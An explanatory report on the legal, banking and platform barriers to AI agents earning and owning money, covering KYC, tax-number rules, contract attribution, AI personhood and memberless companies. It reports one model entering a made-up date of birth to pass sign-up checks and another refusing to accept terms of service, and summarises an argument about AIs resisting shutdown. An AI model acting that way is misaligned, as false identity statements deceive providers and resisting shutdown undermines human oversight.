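# Legal, banking and platform barriers to AI agents earning and holding their own income

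## What would it take for an AI agent to earn and keep its own money?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or a payment account. Agents write software, place advertisements and answer customers, and a few people have given them small businesses to run. The proceeds go to a human or a company because the law does not treat an agent as a person. An agent therefore cannot own money, open a bank account in its own name or be sued. Many websites also forbid automated users.

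A legal person is a human, company or other body that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI agent is not a legal person, and the law treats it more like a tool than like the person using it. That may change in limited ways. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported in November on a draft bill that would let AI agents serve as the legally recognised managers of a new type of company. Nobody had yet introduced the bill in the state's legislature. Even under the bill, an agent would act through a company. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes that company as the body that would sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits, under state supervision.

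### What a $39 guide needs

Running Unattended is an online business that an AI agent, Tally, operates in public. A human set up the accounts, which Tally describes as "bank-side things an AI legally can't do", and then stepped back. Tally began with $100 on a prepaid card and a target of $10,000 in revenue within 60 days. On the business's home page, *A business with nobody at the desk*, it sells a $39 digital playbook for people who want to run an agent the same way. By the end of day 2, it had 24 visitors and no sales.

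That phrase covers several different rules from different sources. The product is very simple, with no stock and nothing to ship, so its seller needs close to the minimum for any online business. The requirements below apply to a seller in the United States.

The site needs a domain name (its address) and hosting (rented computing that keeps it online). *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) follows an imagined founder through both sign-ups. The domain registrar requires an email address, a password, contact details, a credit card and a code from the founder's phone. The cloud provider requires business details and, again, a means of payment. Both processes are designed for a human user.

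Part of that has since changed. Cloudflare (2026), which sells domains and hosting, announced in April that agents could open an account, buy a domain and publish a site on behalf of their users. The human is still the customer and has to accept the terms of service. Stripe, a payments company, vouches for the identity of the logged-in human and gives Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never handles a card number. By default, Stripe also caps the agent's spending at $100 a month with any one provider. Opening an email account requires less, often just solving a puzzle meant to keep out software and entering a code sent by text message.

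The seller then needs a seller account and a payment processor that accepts card payments and passes the proceeds to the seller's bank. Running Unattended uses Stripe for its checkout. On a marketplace, the seller account would be a separate step with its own rules.

At this point the checks become much stricter because of know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks and other financial firms to identify a customer before opening an account and to monitor the account afterwards. If the customer is a company, the firm usually has to identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. The details differ by country, but Stripe's *identity verification* guide summarizes the rules as collecting information about whoever receives the funds and then checking it.

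Under Stripe's general terms, only people aged 13 or over may open an account, and anyone under 18 must add an adult representative. Opening the account through a company does not remove the need for a person. According to Stripe's *Business Rep/Owner Tax ID requirements for US Companies*, Stripe must verify the individuals associated with every US account, so that people cannot hide money laundering or tax evasion behind complicated company structures. Stripe's *Acceptable verification documents by country* lists a passport, a driver's licence or another government ID as proof of identity, and these require a date of birth, which an AI agent does not have.

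If the seller is a company, it also needs a tax number, and it needs that number before it can open a bank account, as the law firm Nossaman explains in Nossaman's *EIN Kleine Komplikation*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, issues the number only to an applicant that names a "responsible party", someone who owns or controls the business and manages its funds. IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* specifies that this must be a person and not an entity, with an exception for government bodies. The law firm Krieg DeVault dates the rule to May 2019 and spells out that it means a natural person with a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. A company that owns a company that owns a company still has to produce a human. (A human who sells without a company can usually give a Social Security number instead.)

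The bank account comes next. Meow, a firm that markets business accounts for agents to operate, explains in *The One-Prompt Business* that a human forms the company, and the agent starts the account application only after the tax number arrives a week or two later. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* adds that each authorised signer must supply a government photo ID, because the bank has to verify the humans who control the account. Meow has a commercial reason to stress how much an agent can do alone, so its insistence on a human here is stronger evidence that one is needed.

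The playbook's terms of sale also promise the buyer a refund, which is worth little unless someone is liable for it. Liability is the legal duty to answer for a loss or a broken promise, usually by paying. It requires someone whom a court can order to pay, and in practice someone with money. Under Stripe's terms for Luxembourg, when the business is a sole proprietorship rather than a company, its representative accepts personal liability for its obligations to customers. An agent cannot take that role because it cannot be a defendant. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) also observes that an agent faces no real consequence for breaking a contract beyond termination.

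### Deciding, receiving, controlling and owning

An agent "earning independently" can mean that it decides what to sell, receives the money, controls where the money goes, or legally owns the money. Running Unattended gives a different answer for each meaning.

Tally chooses the product, the price and where to look for customers, within rules that forbid spam, fake reviews and posing as a human. It does not legally receive the money, since a buyer's $39 passes through accounts that the human set up. Its control is partial, since it can spend from the prepaid card and holds a few access keys with narrow powers. According to Tally's log, the off switch, a file named STOP, works in the cloud only because the agent chooses to obey it, while the card and the keys constrain the agent whatever it chooses. Many owners will probably want a similar arrangement. *How to Count AIs*, a legal paper from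 March 2026, predicts that users will not want to give agents unlimited access to their bank accounts and wallets, and proposes a special kind of company to hold the assets that agents use.

Ownership is the clearest of the four. The human owns Running Unattended. If that human closed the business and kept the balance, Tally would have no legal claim to the money and could not go to court over it.

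In ordinary life, too, one person can own property that another controls. The IRS gives the example of a minor child who is entitled to an entity's property but has no authority to manage it. Conversely, an AI agent with a crypto wallet can control property without being entitled to it. The wallet holds the secret key that authorises transfers of digital tokens. If the wallet is self-custodied, whoever has the key controls the tokens, with no bank or exchange in between. Software can generate such a key by itself, without an identity check.

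Xu writes that today's agents cannot hold assets, but also that an agent could create a key pair the moment it starts running and begin to transact at once. Both claims can be true if the first is about owning assets and the second is about controlling them. A wallet can give an agent practical control of money, but it does not make the agent a legal person, so it leaves open who owns the tokens and who owes the tax or the refund.

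### Three grades of independence

How much an AI agent's lack of legal status matters depends on how much of the business a human still handles. A delegated agent acts for a person or company, which sets its limits and owns the money throughout. A human-backed agent makes the business decisions, while a person or company supplies the legal identity, signs documents and answers for losses. An ownerless agent pays its own running costs, and no identifiable person owns it, controls it or answers for it.

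The $39 guide can be sold at any of these grades. Suppose a human writes the guide, sets the price and tells an agent to build the site and handle refunds. That agent is delegated. Its user meets all the requirements for a legal person, so those don't stop it, but it can still fail if a provider refuses to deal with software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley attributed this to the lack of agreed standards for verifying an agent, confirming what the customer authorised and deciding who is liable when something goes wrong.

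Running Unattended is itself human-backed. The tax number, the bank account and the identity check would each stop Tally if it were alone, but not once the human has dealt with them. Most current experiments are also human-backed. For instance, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that received a working phone app, a checking account with $250 and a $100 virtual card before it made any decisions.

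The human in this arrangement must do more than lend their name. The IRS bars nominees from applying for a tax number, and it defines them as people who have limited authority during a company's formation and little or no control over its assets. Someone who lent their name to an agent's company but had no say over its money would look much like a nominee. It is less clear how far a genuine owner is liable for what the agent does. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who hands a start-up to a team of agents and exercises no oversight, and it treats holding that founder liable for the agents' acts as a real legal difficulty.

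If Tally's owner vanished and nobody took over, the site might stay up for a while, but nobody would be there to answer a request for identity documents or report a new responsible party to the IRS, which expects notice within 60 days. Nossaman says the rule is meant to prevent fraud and reduce the number of "zombie entities" that have no live person for the tax authority to contact, and an ownerless business would be very close to one.

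| Step | Does it require a legal person? | If a human or company backs the agent | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and hosting | Yes, to accept the terms, though identity checks can be light | The agent can do most of the work | It needs a provider that does not ask who the customer is |
| Email | Formally, as a party to the terms | Either can sign up | Possible, but phone codes may block it |
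| Seller account and payment processor | Yes, with a verified human | The human passes the check once | Stopped |
| Tax number | Yes, with a named human | The human is the responsible party | Stopped |
| Bank account | Yes, with a human signer | The agent may prepare the application and use the account | Stopped |
| Terms of sale | Yes, as the party making the promise | The human or company is the seller | The agent can publish terms that bind nobody |
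| Someone to sue | Yes | The human or company | Nobody, unless a court traces a person behind it |

An ownerless agent could skip the middle rows by selling the guide for a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. It would then receive and control the money. Xu suggests replacing the last two rows with a smart contract, which is code on a blockchain that holds the buyer's payment and releases it only when preset conditions are met. This suits a computation whose result a machine can check better than it suits a $39 guide. Code can confirm that a file arrived, but it can't as easily settle a complaint that the file was not worth the money.

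### Barriers other than skill

A barrier other than skill, as the term is used here, is anything that would still stop an agent that did every part of the work as well as the best human in the trade. Examples include a demand for a Social Security number, a bank's decision to keep agents out, and a website's ban on automated users, however human the agent's work may look. Failure to find customers is a skill problem. The losses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a December 2026 test of AI-run businesses, also count as a skill problem because the agents had their accounts and the businesses still lost money.

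Some barriers are mixed, because a more capable agent may meet a requirement that stops a weaker one. Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall*, a first-hand account from an AI-run firm, blames its failed registrations on identity and not on competence. Its own examples are less uniform than that. An image puzzle is a test that a better agent might pass, and an email address with a poor reputation is something a better agent might know to avoid. A text-message code is harder, since it depends on somebody letting the agent have a phone number. *168 Cycles Blocked* (2026) 

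draws a similarly firm line: every goal its agent completed needed no credentials, and every goal that stalled needed at least one that the agent could not obtain for itself. That is a single deployment, and the credentials in question sat behind puzzles as well as identity checks, so it cannot show how much a stronger model would have got through.

An agent's willingness to complete a sign-up form matters as well as its ability to do so. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the three models in the Andon Labs test handled these forms. All three could fill them in, but the more scrupulous models got less far. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a made-up date of birth, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do because it would be a false statement about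 identity.

Neon got past the check without meeting the requirement, although a count of completed sign-ups would put it ahead here. If the provider later asks for a document to match the date, as Stripe does, the agent has none to send.

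## Can an AI agent make a contract or own property?

An AI agent can form a contract for its user, but it cannot be a party to the contract or own the income from it. US law has let software accept terms on a user's behalf since 2000, though GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service for the business it was running.

When a visitor buys the $39 guide from Running Unattended, the contract is between the visitor and the human who owns the business, even if the owner doesn't learn of the sale until a week later. Tally, the agent, only handles the offer and the acceptance. Lawyers would call this a contract formed through an agent. If the contract were with the agent, Tally itself would be the seller, so it would owe any refund and could sue a buyer who failed to pay. Existing law has many rules for contracts formed through programs. They settle who is bound by the program's actions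 and, less completely, whose knowledge counts when a deal goes wrong.

### Whom does the program bind?

Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start an action or respond to a message without a human reviewing it. Its official comments give two examples. In one, an online bookseller's website takes and confirms orders by itself. In the other, a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier's computer, which accepts the order and processes the shipment.

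The central rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Massachusetts's version, the General Court's *Section 14*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or what terms they reached. A program and a human can also form a contract. In their introduction to the Act, the drafters explain that a program's acts bind its user because they see the program as a tool with no will of its own, and people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use.

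Suppose Tally answers an email by agreeing to let a chain of bookshops print unlimited copies of the guide for $39. The owner could not get out of the deal just by showing that no human had read the email. The owner might still have a defence under the ordinary law of mistake, which the Act leaves mostly unchanged.

The drafters foresaw software like Tally. One comment describes programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and it suggests that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent to cover them. That would bring more software under the rule without making any of it a party. The Act defines a transaction as occurring between two or more persons. The same comments describe an electronic agent as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it, which weighs against treating an AI agent as "any other legal or commercial entity", the last item in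 the Act's list of persons.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a matching rule and, in the text that OpenJurist reproduces, defines an electronic agent in almost the same words. A contract does not lose its legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a technology vendor, quotes this condition and points out that the statute never explains what makes an action attributable. That rarely matters for a business with a known owner, but an agent without one may be unable to meet the condition.

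UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade-law commission, goes into more detail in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a program's actions. If they have not agreed, it attributes each action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising outcome alone does not change this. Under the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For Tally, all three factors point to the owner, not the company that supplies the AI model. The guide avoids the word "decision" for what a program does, because the word might imply that the program has a will.

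An optional article limits this result for deals like the one with the bookshops. The chain could not rely on Tally's reply if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the chain knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. A bookseller should probably realise that the owner did not expect to give unlimited printing rights for the price of one copy. A slightly generous discount would not raise the same doubt, so the owner would have to honour it.

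Businesses can also settle such questions in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set of standard terms being drafted for the European Law Institute that builds on the UN text. The institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Contract law often depends on what somebody knew. For instance, a seller who realises that the buyer has misread the price may not be able to enforce the sale. If two programs made the deal, there may have been no person involved who could notice the mistake.

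The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that based its prices on the other orders there. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had coded in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders to work from. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. With few orders left, B2C2's program used its fallback price. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether were short of collateral and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for more than 3,000 bitcoin in 13 trades, at roughly 250 times the market rate.

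Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that its two customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. But nobody at B2C2 had been aware of the trades as they happened. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the code until the programs formed the contract. The court found that Boonen had not been trying to profit from a price he knew, or ought to have known, only a mistaken party would accept. He had wanted to keep the program running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

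The court extended the period beyond the writing of the code because otherwise someone could discover a fault later, leave the program running to exploit it, and argue that the code was written in good faith.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the court should ask what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades took place. There was good evidence of that, because B2C2 looked at the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

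It is unclear how much of this applies to AI agents. The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen chose the number 10 himself, but no person wrote Tally's email to the bookshops. Tally's "programmer" could be the company that trained the model, which knew nothing about the guide, or the owner who wrote the instructions. The judgment refers at one point to the knowledge of "a programmer or the person running the algorithm", which supports looking at what the owner knew.

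Even so, there is a gap when only the agent detects a mistake. The bookshops' email could make it obvious that they think the price includes translation rights, and Tally could detect the error and close the deal quickly without the owner seeing any of it. Under the majority's approach, the bookshops might have no remedy, because no human knew about the mistake. Mance's approach would instead have a court ask what the owner would have thought after reading the email. The trial judge in the case had expected the law to develop here, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

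### When nobody stands behind the program

All of these rules require a person behind the agent, whether a user, a programmer or the "person to be bound". An ownerless agent may not have one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner died. Its customers would have nobody to sue for a refund.

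The agent, too, risks not getting what it is owed. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a hypothetical agent that buys market data, does not receive it, and sues for the data or a refund. A start-up that owned the agent could bring that case in its own name, but an ownerless agent could not, so it would have to avoid any deal in which it performs before being paid. Its customers would worry about paying before it performs. Small purchases with instant delivery might still be possible, but credit, long projects and warranties would be much harder.

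A court would probably look hard for a person behind an agent before accepting that there was none. When an owner dies, the property normally passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state, so an agent that nobody is watching may still have a legal owner. Someone who deliberately released an agent and then abandoned it might also count as its user, because the UN guide does not require a user to know about each of the system's actions. The difficult cases are those where the person cannot be found or where, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, contributors around the world wrote the code and no single one is clearly responsible.

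An AI agent cannot own property either. Controlling the tokens in a crypto wallet does not make the agent their owner, so it could not sue to recover them if a thief copied the wallet's key and took them.

### No legal system is known to have made an AI a person

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) conclude in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that current law universally treats AI systems as objects, which cannot hold rights or duties. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) dismisses one apparent exception, Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, as a publicity stunt. Brensing (2026) reports in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Switzerland all rejected patent applications naming an AI system, DABUS, as an inventor, on the ground that only a human can be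 one.

A legal person does not have to be human, or even conscious. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River that status in 2017. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could give an AI the same status, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

Alexander and colleagues separate two kinds of legal personhood that people often confuse. Humans have legal personhood because of what they are, and a state can hardly ever take it away, whereas companies have it because a legislature finds it useful, and the law can dissolve them. On this account, when a river is given legal personhood, the person is strictly an organisation, with humans acting for it, that has rights and duties concerning the river. An AI given corporate-style personhood would be in a similar position, and its right to keep its earnings would last only as long as the legislature wished.

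Some US states have acted to prevent any of this. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law, House Bill 249, that stops government bodies from granting or recognising such personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, is more relevant to an agent's income because it would bar AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and attribute whatever they generate to the people or organisations responsible for them. It would also stop an AI from serving as a company's manager, a role that Delaware's draft bill would open to it. The Ohio bill will lapse if it does not pass before the state's legislative session ends in December 2026.

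These bans change little today, since no state was granting AI systems legal personhood. They would matter if courts began to recognise AI systems as legal persons case by case, or if one state granted that status and AI agents recognised there did business in another.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a special legal status for robots. The most advanced might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The request was not binding. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed the status. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, stating in a new resolution on liability that AI systems have no legal personality. Brensing counts the EU's AI Act of 2024 among the many frameworks that treat AI as a tool under human control.

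### Registering every agent to somebody

One way to make someone answerable for an ownerless agent is to require registration before it can make contracts. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss a rule under which any agent that enters a contract must be registered to an identified human or entity, who is legally accountable for everything it does. They compare this with the identity systems that markets already depend on. Companies, for example, must register with a state before they can sue and be sued in its courts.

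Hadfield and Koh also set out the main objections. The law seldom holds people liable for events they could not foresee or control. A person represented by a human agent is usually bound only by acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. An instruction like "go make $1 million" sets almost no limits on authority, and the user may have no reliable way to add them. Hadfield and Koh conclude that new liability rules would probably be necessary.

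For contracts, the change would be smaller than this suggests. The US statutes and the UN model law already attribute a program's deals to its user, whether or not the user foresaw them. They treat the program as a tool, so the limits on a human agent's authority do not automatically apply. The objections are stronger when an AI agent injures a stranger, because liability then often depends on what the defendant could have foreseen.

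Brensing's deeper criticism is that the human's responsibility becomes a formality once the agent decides for itself what to do. He argues that tracing an agent's acts to a human makes sense while the human has real control, even indirect control, but does not help if no human was ever meaningfully involved. A supporter of registration could reply that the rule is meant to keep such agents from trading, because people who do not want to be responsible for an agent they cannot control should not register it, and an unregistered agent should not trade.

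The effect of registering each AI agent to a human or company depends on enforcement. A bank or card processor can refuse an unregistered agent, but a stranger who accepts tokens from it may never check whether it is registered. Registration could keep ownerless agents out of ordinary commerce, but they could still deal with each other and with people who do not care about registration. It also would not let an agent own its income, because the money would belong to the registered human or company.

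### Suing an agent as if it were a ship

Leibo and colleagues propose a way to hold ownerless AI agents accountable. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI could be sued without having a vote or being considered conscious. Their model is maritime law, which allows claims against a ship itself because a ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can seize the ship and, if the owner does not come forward to settle the claim, sell it to pay the judgment. Similarly, a court could seize an ownerless agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would first need a stable address, perhaps an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that people could find it and hold it to its obligations.

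Alexander and colleagues reject the analogy to lawsuits against objects as an argument for personhood. They explain that such a lawsuit gives the court power over property when the people with a claim to it are absent or unknown, but gives the object no legal standing. For example, the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828 without treating the casks as persons.

Leibo and colleagues can reply that they ask what is useful, and a defendant whose assets a court can take is useful whatever lawyers call it. The dispute is therefore partly verbal, but it still affects an agent's income. If courts can seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a legal person, they can pay the victims of its mistakes without giving it any right to own money. The ship analogy supports suing agents much better than it supports letting them keep a profit.

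It also has practical limits. A ship is valuable, hard to copy and has to come into port. An agent's software may exist in many copies in different countries, and arresting one of them would not stop the others. Its tokens may be in a wallet that nobody can open without the key.

### What could a court take from an agent?

Chesterman's main objection is that a judgment against an AI person would be an "empty formality" if that person owned nothing. He also fears that legal personhood for AI would shield engineers and developers from liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, for example, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect the damages from the car. Companies can already abuse limited liability in a similar way, and courts sometimes look behind a company to reach its owners.

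Hadfield and Koh accept the premise and propose a version of personhood in which an agent could sue and be sued in its own name only if it also had assets in that name, under its control, that a court could seize. This answers the objection that personhood would be empty, at least up to the value of the assets. But someone has to provide the assets, and a developer would have an incentive to provide as little as the rule allowed. How much would be enough, and whether insurance could cover it, are questions about compensation more than about personhood.

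Penalties are also meant to deter, not just to compensate, and an agent cannot feel shame or fear prison. The best reply is that a penalty can deter an agent without those feelings. An agent that pays for its own servers stops running when its money is gone, and one that plans ahead to reach a goal has reason to avoid that. It is uncertain whether real agents would respond this way. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that developers cannot be sure what goals their systems are pursuing, and a fine deters only an agent whose goals require the money.

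### Property as a reason not to fight

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue for contract and property rights on different grounds. They consider future AI systems that are highly capable and have goals that conflict with human ones. Humans would want to shut down or retrain such a system, and the system would want to prevent that. The result would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better by striking first, whatever it expected the other to do, although both would be better off with peace.

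Salib and Goldstein propose trade as the solution. If an AI can make enforceable contracts and keep what it earns, both sides would lose valuable future deals in a conflict. Peace becomes the better choice once those deals are worth more than the gain from attacking. The AI needs property rights because a payment is worth little if the other side can take it back at will, and it needs access to the courts so that promises to it are credible. Salib and Goldstein think a bare promise not to switch an AI off would be less effective, because humans would gain nothing by keeping that promise.

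One objection to letting AIs own property is that an AI with hostile goals could spend its earnings on computing capacity, allies or weapons. Another is that an AI far stronger than humanity might have no use for human trading partners. Salib and Goldstein answer the second objection with comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is better at everything gains by concentrating on what it does best and leaving other work to others. Trade would therefore have some value to the AI, but it might still gain more by force in some cases.

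Their argument also has little bearing on today's agents. Tally is not in a standoff with its owner and obeys an off switch that it could ignore, so giving it its own bank balance would not prevent any conflict. The case for doing so would have to rest on convenience, and Chesterman suggests a simpler way to achieve that, which is to use existing forms of company, with limits on liability that are open and subject to the usual rules. Brensing favours limited personhood but proposes a similar structure. Each AI system would act through an operating company with a restricted purpose, under a holding company that humans control. He is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

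## Can a company or trust serve as the agent's legal identity?

A company can serve as an agent's legal identity as long as a human owns it. A company is a legal person, and its owners can let an AI agent make the decisions. A wrapper company is a company, trust or similar body set up so that an agent's decisions take effect through a legal person. Tally's owner could put Running Unattended into one, but would then own the company and, through it, the money. It is much harder to set up a wrapper company with no owner, in which the agent controls the profits and no human is entitled to them.

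### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that US law already allows this. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a US business form whose owners, known as members, usually don't have to pay its debts. The members can write most of the rules for running it in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

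1. A founder registers an LLC with a state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

If Tally's owner did this, the company would own the domain, the guide and the bank balance. Someone who bought the $39 guide would have a contract with the company. Tally would still not be a legal person, but its decisions would have legal effect because the operating agreement would require the company to follow them.

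The software needs outputs that other people can verify, but it doesn't need to be intelligent, so a simple program that brokers cloud storage would do. The company would still be subject to ordinary regulation, and people could still sue it. If nobody responded to a lawsuit, the court could rule against the company by default, so Bayern suggests that the founder hire a lawyer in advance whose only power is to defend the company.

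Shawn Bayern says that these structures "already work today", though he accepts that everything in law is open to dispute (*A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations*, Cambridge University Press, 2021).

### Can the company outlive its last member?

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that this is a default rule, so the founder can change it in the operating agreement. The official comment to the 2013 version supports him, because it lists only the rules on dissolution by a court or by the state as ones the agreement cannot change. Virginia's statute sets no default time limit.

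A dissolved company also continues to exist while it winds up, which can take years, and it can sue and be sued during that time. This would be only limited help to an agent, since a company that is winding up is supposed to be closing its business.

Bayern's main critic on this point, Matt Scherer, argues that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern answers that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes situations in which an LLC survives without members. Several states also allow "shelf" companies, which lawyers register before adding members.

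Those examples show that lawmakers accepted companies having no owner for a time, either between owners or before the first one. They are weaker evidence that lawmakers accepted a company that will never have an owner again, and Bayern acknowledges that a shelf company differs from a business run by software. His argument about default rules is better, because it would allow the founder to remove the time limit.

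Scherer's broader objection is that courts would reject the result as absurd, whatever the statutes say. Bayern asks how such a case would reach a court. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is unclear what legal claim the neighbours would have, or who should get the house if the court dissolved the company. An online business might have completed millions of transactions by then. Bayern's argument works well against strangers who merely dislike the arrangement, but less well against an unpaid supplier or a tax authority, who would have a claim and a good reason to ask a court to look behind the company.

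Bayern also proposes alternatives in case a court requires the LLC to have members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could appoint 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to vote against everything. At most 980 votes would be available for a change, so the members could never overrule the software. Four friends who supported the project could get much the same result with a rule requiring unanimity.

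He distinguishes all of these from the simplest arrangement, in which the founder remains the only member and promises not to interfere. The founder can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money. Most human-backed agents are set up this way.

If even one state accepted one of these designs, other states would probably recognise the company, because US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. In a post for the University of Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such companies.

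### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts that software can lawfully control a company and considers this dangerous. A newspaper version of *Algorithmic entities* (2018) says the consensus among legal scholars is that such control is lawful, although Scherer had been publishing objections since 2017.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) warns that a company would give an algorithm an identity it could use to trade and build up wealth while hiding that no human was in charge. Its greatest advantage over human-run businesses would be in crime, because nobody can arrest or imprison it. LoPucki also doubts that governments could regulate such companies. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction if the rules become stricter. States that compete for registrations also have little incentive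 to tighten their rules.

In his 2019 essay, Bayern defers the question of overall benefits and dangers but argues that the law should deal with abuse directly. He notes that people have long used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive property, and nobody concludes from this that LLCs are absurd. He also describes a harmless company without members, which would automatically award grants to anyone who produces a verified mathematical proof. This is a reasonable reply to Scherer, but it does not address LoPucki's concern that competition between states would prevent any of them from controlling the abuse.

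LoPucki's timing now looks too early. The 2018 article reports that most commentators thought the technology of the day, such as programs that had beaten champions at Go, could run a profitable business, but far more capable agents have since lost money in the Andon Labs test.

### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Some governments have written laws for organisations that software partly runs. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members usually vote with crypto tokens and whose rules operate through smart contracts. Wyoming created a form of LLC for DAOs in 2021. According to the law firm guide *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (Dilendorf, 2021), an LLC qualifies if its founding document, the articles of organisation, includes a statement that it is a DAO. The state's ordinary LLC law applies to anything the DAO rules do not cover.

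Wyoming's statute lets the articles leave management to an algorithm, but only if people can update the smart contracts involved. It also provides for one or more members and requires a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that receives legal papers. Under Wyoming's ordinary LLC law, Dilendorf explains, if a company loses all its members, the last one or that person's legal representative has 90 consecutive days to designate a new member. This rule is designed to bring people back into the company, so it conflicts with the aim of Bayern's fourth step, which is to remove them.

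The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state, passed its own DAO law in 2022. It also offers a limited liability company that has a registered agent in the islands and that smart contracts can help manage. Both laws give software an official role in running a company, but neither makes the software a legal person or the owner of the company's money.

Even a company registered abroad must name a human as its responsible party if it needs a US tax number, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025). If that person cannot get a US taxpayer number, the applicant writes "foreign" in the box for it. A company with no US base cannot use the online form, so somebody has to apply by telephone, fax or post.

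### Did Manfred incorporate itself?

In May 2026 a start-up called ClawBank announced that an AI agent, Manfred, had incorporated itself. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred completed the tax-number application, opened an insured bank account in its company's name and set up a crypto wallet, and no human signed the founding documents. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, calls the result a "zero-human company".

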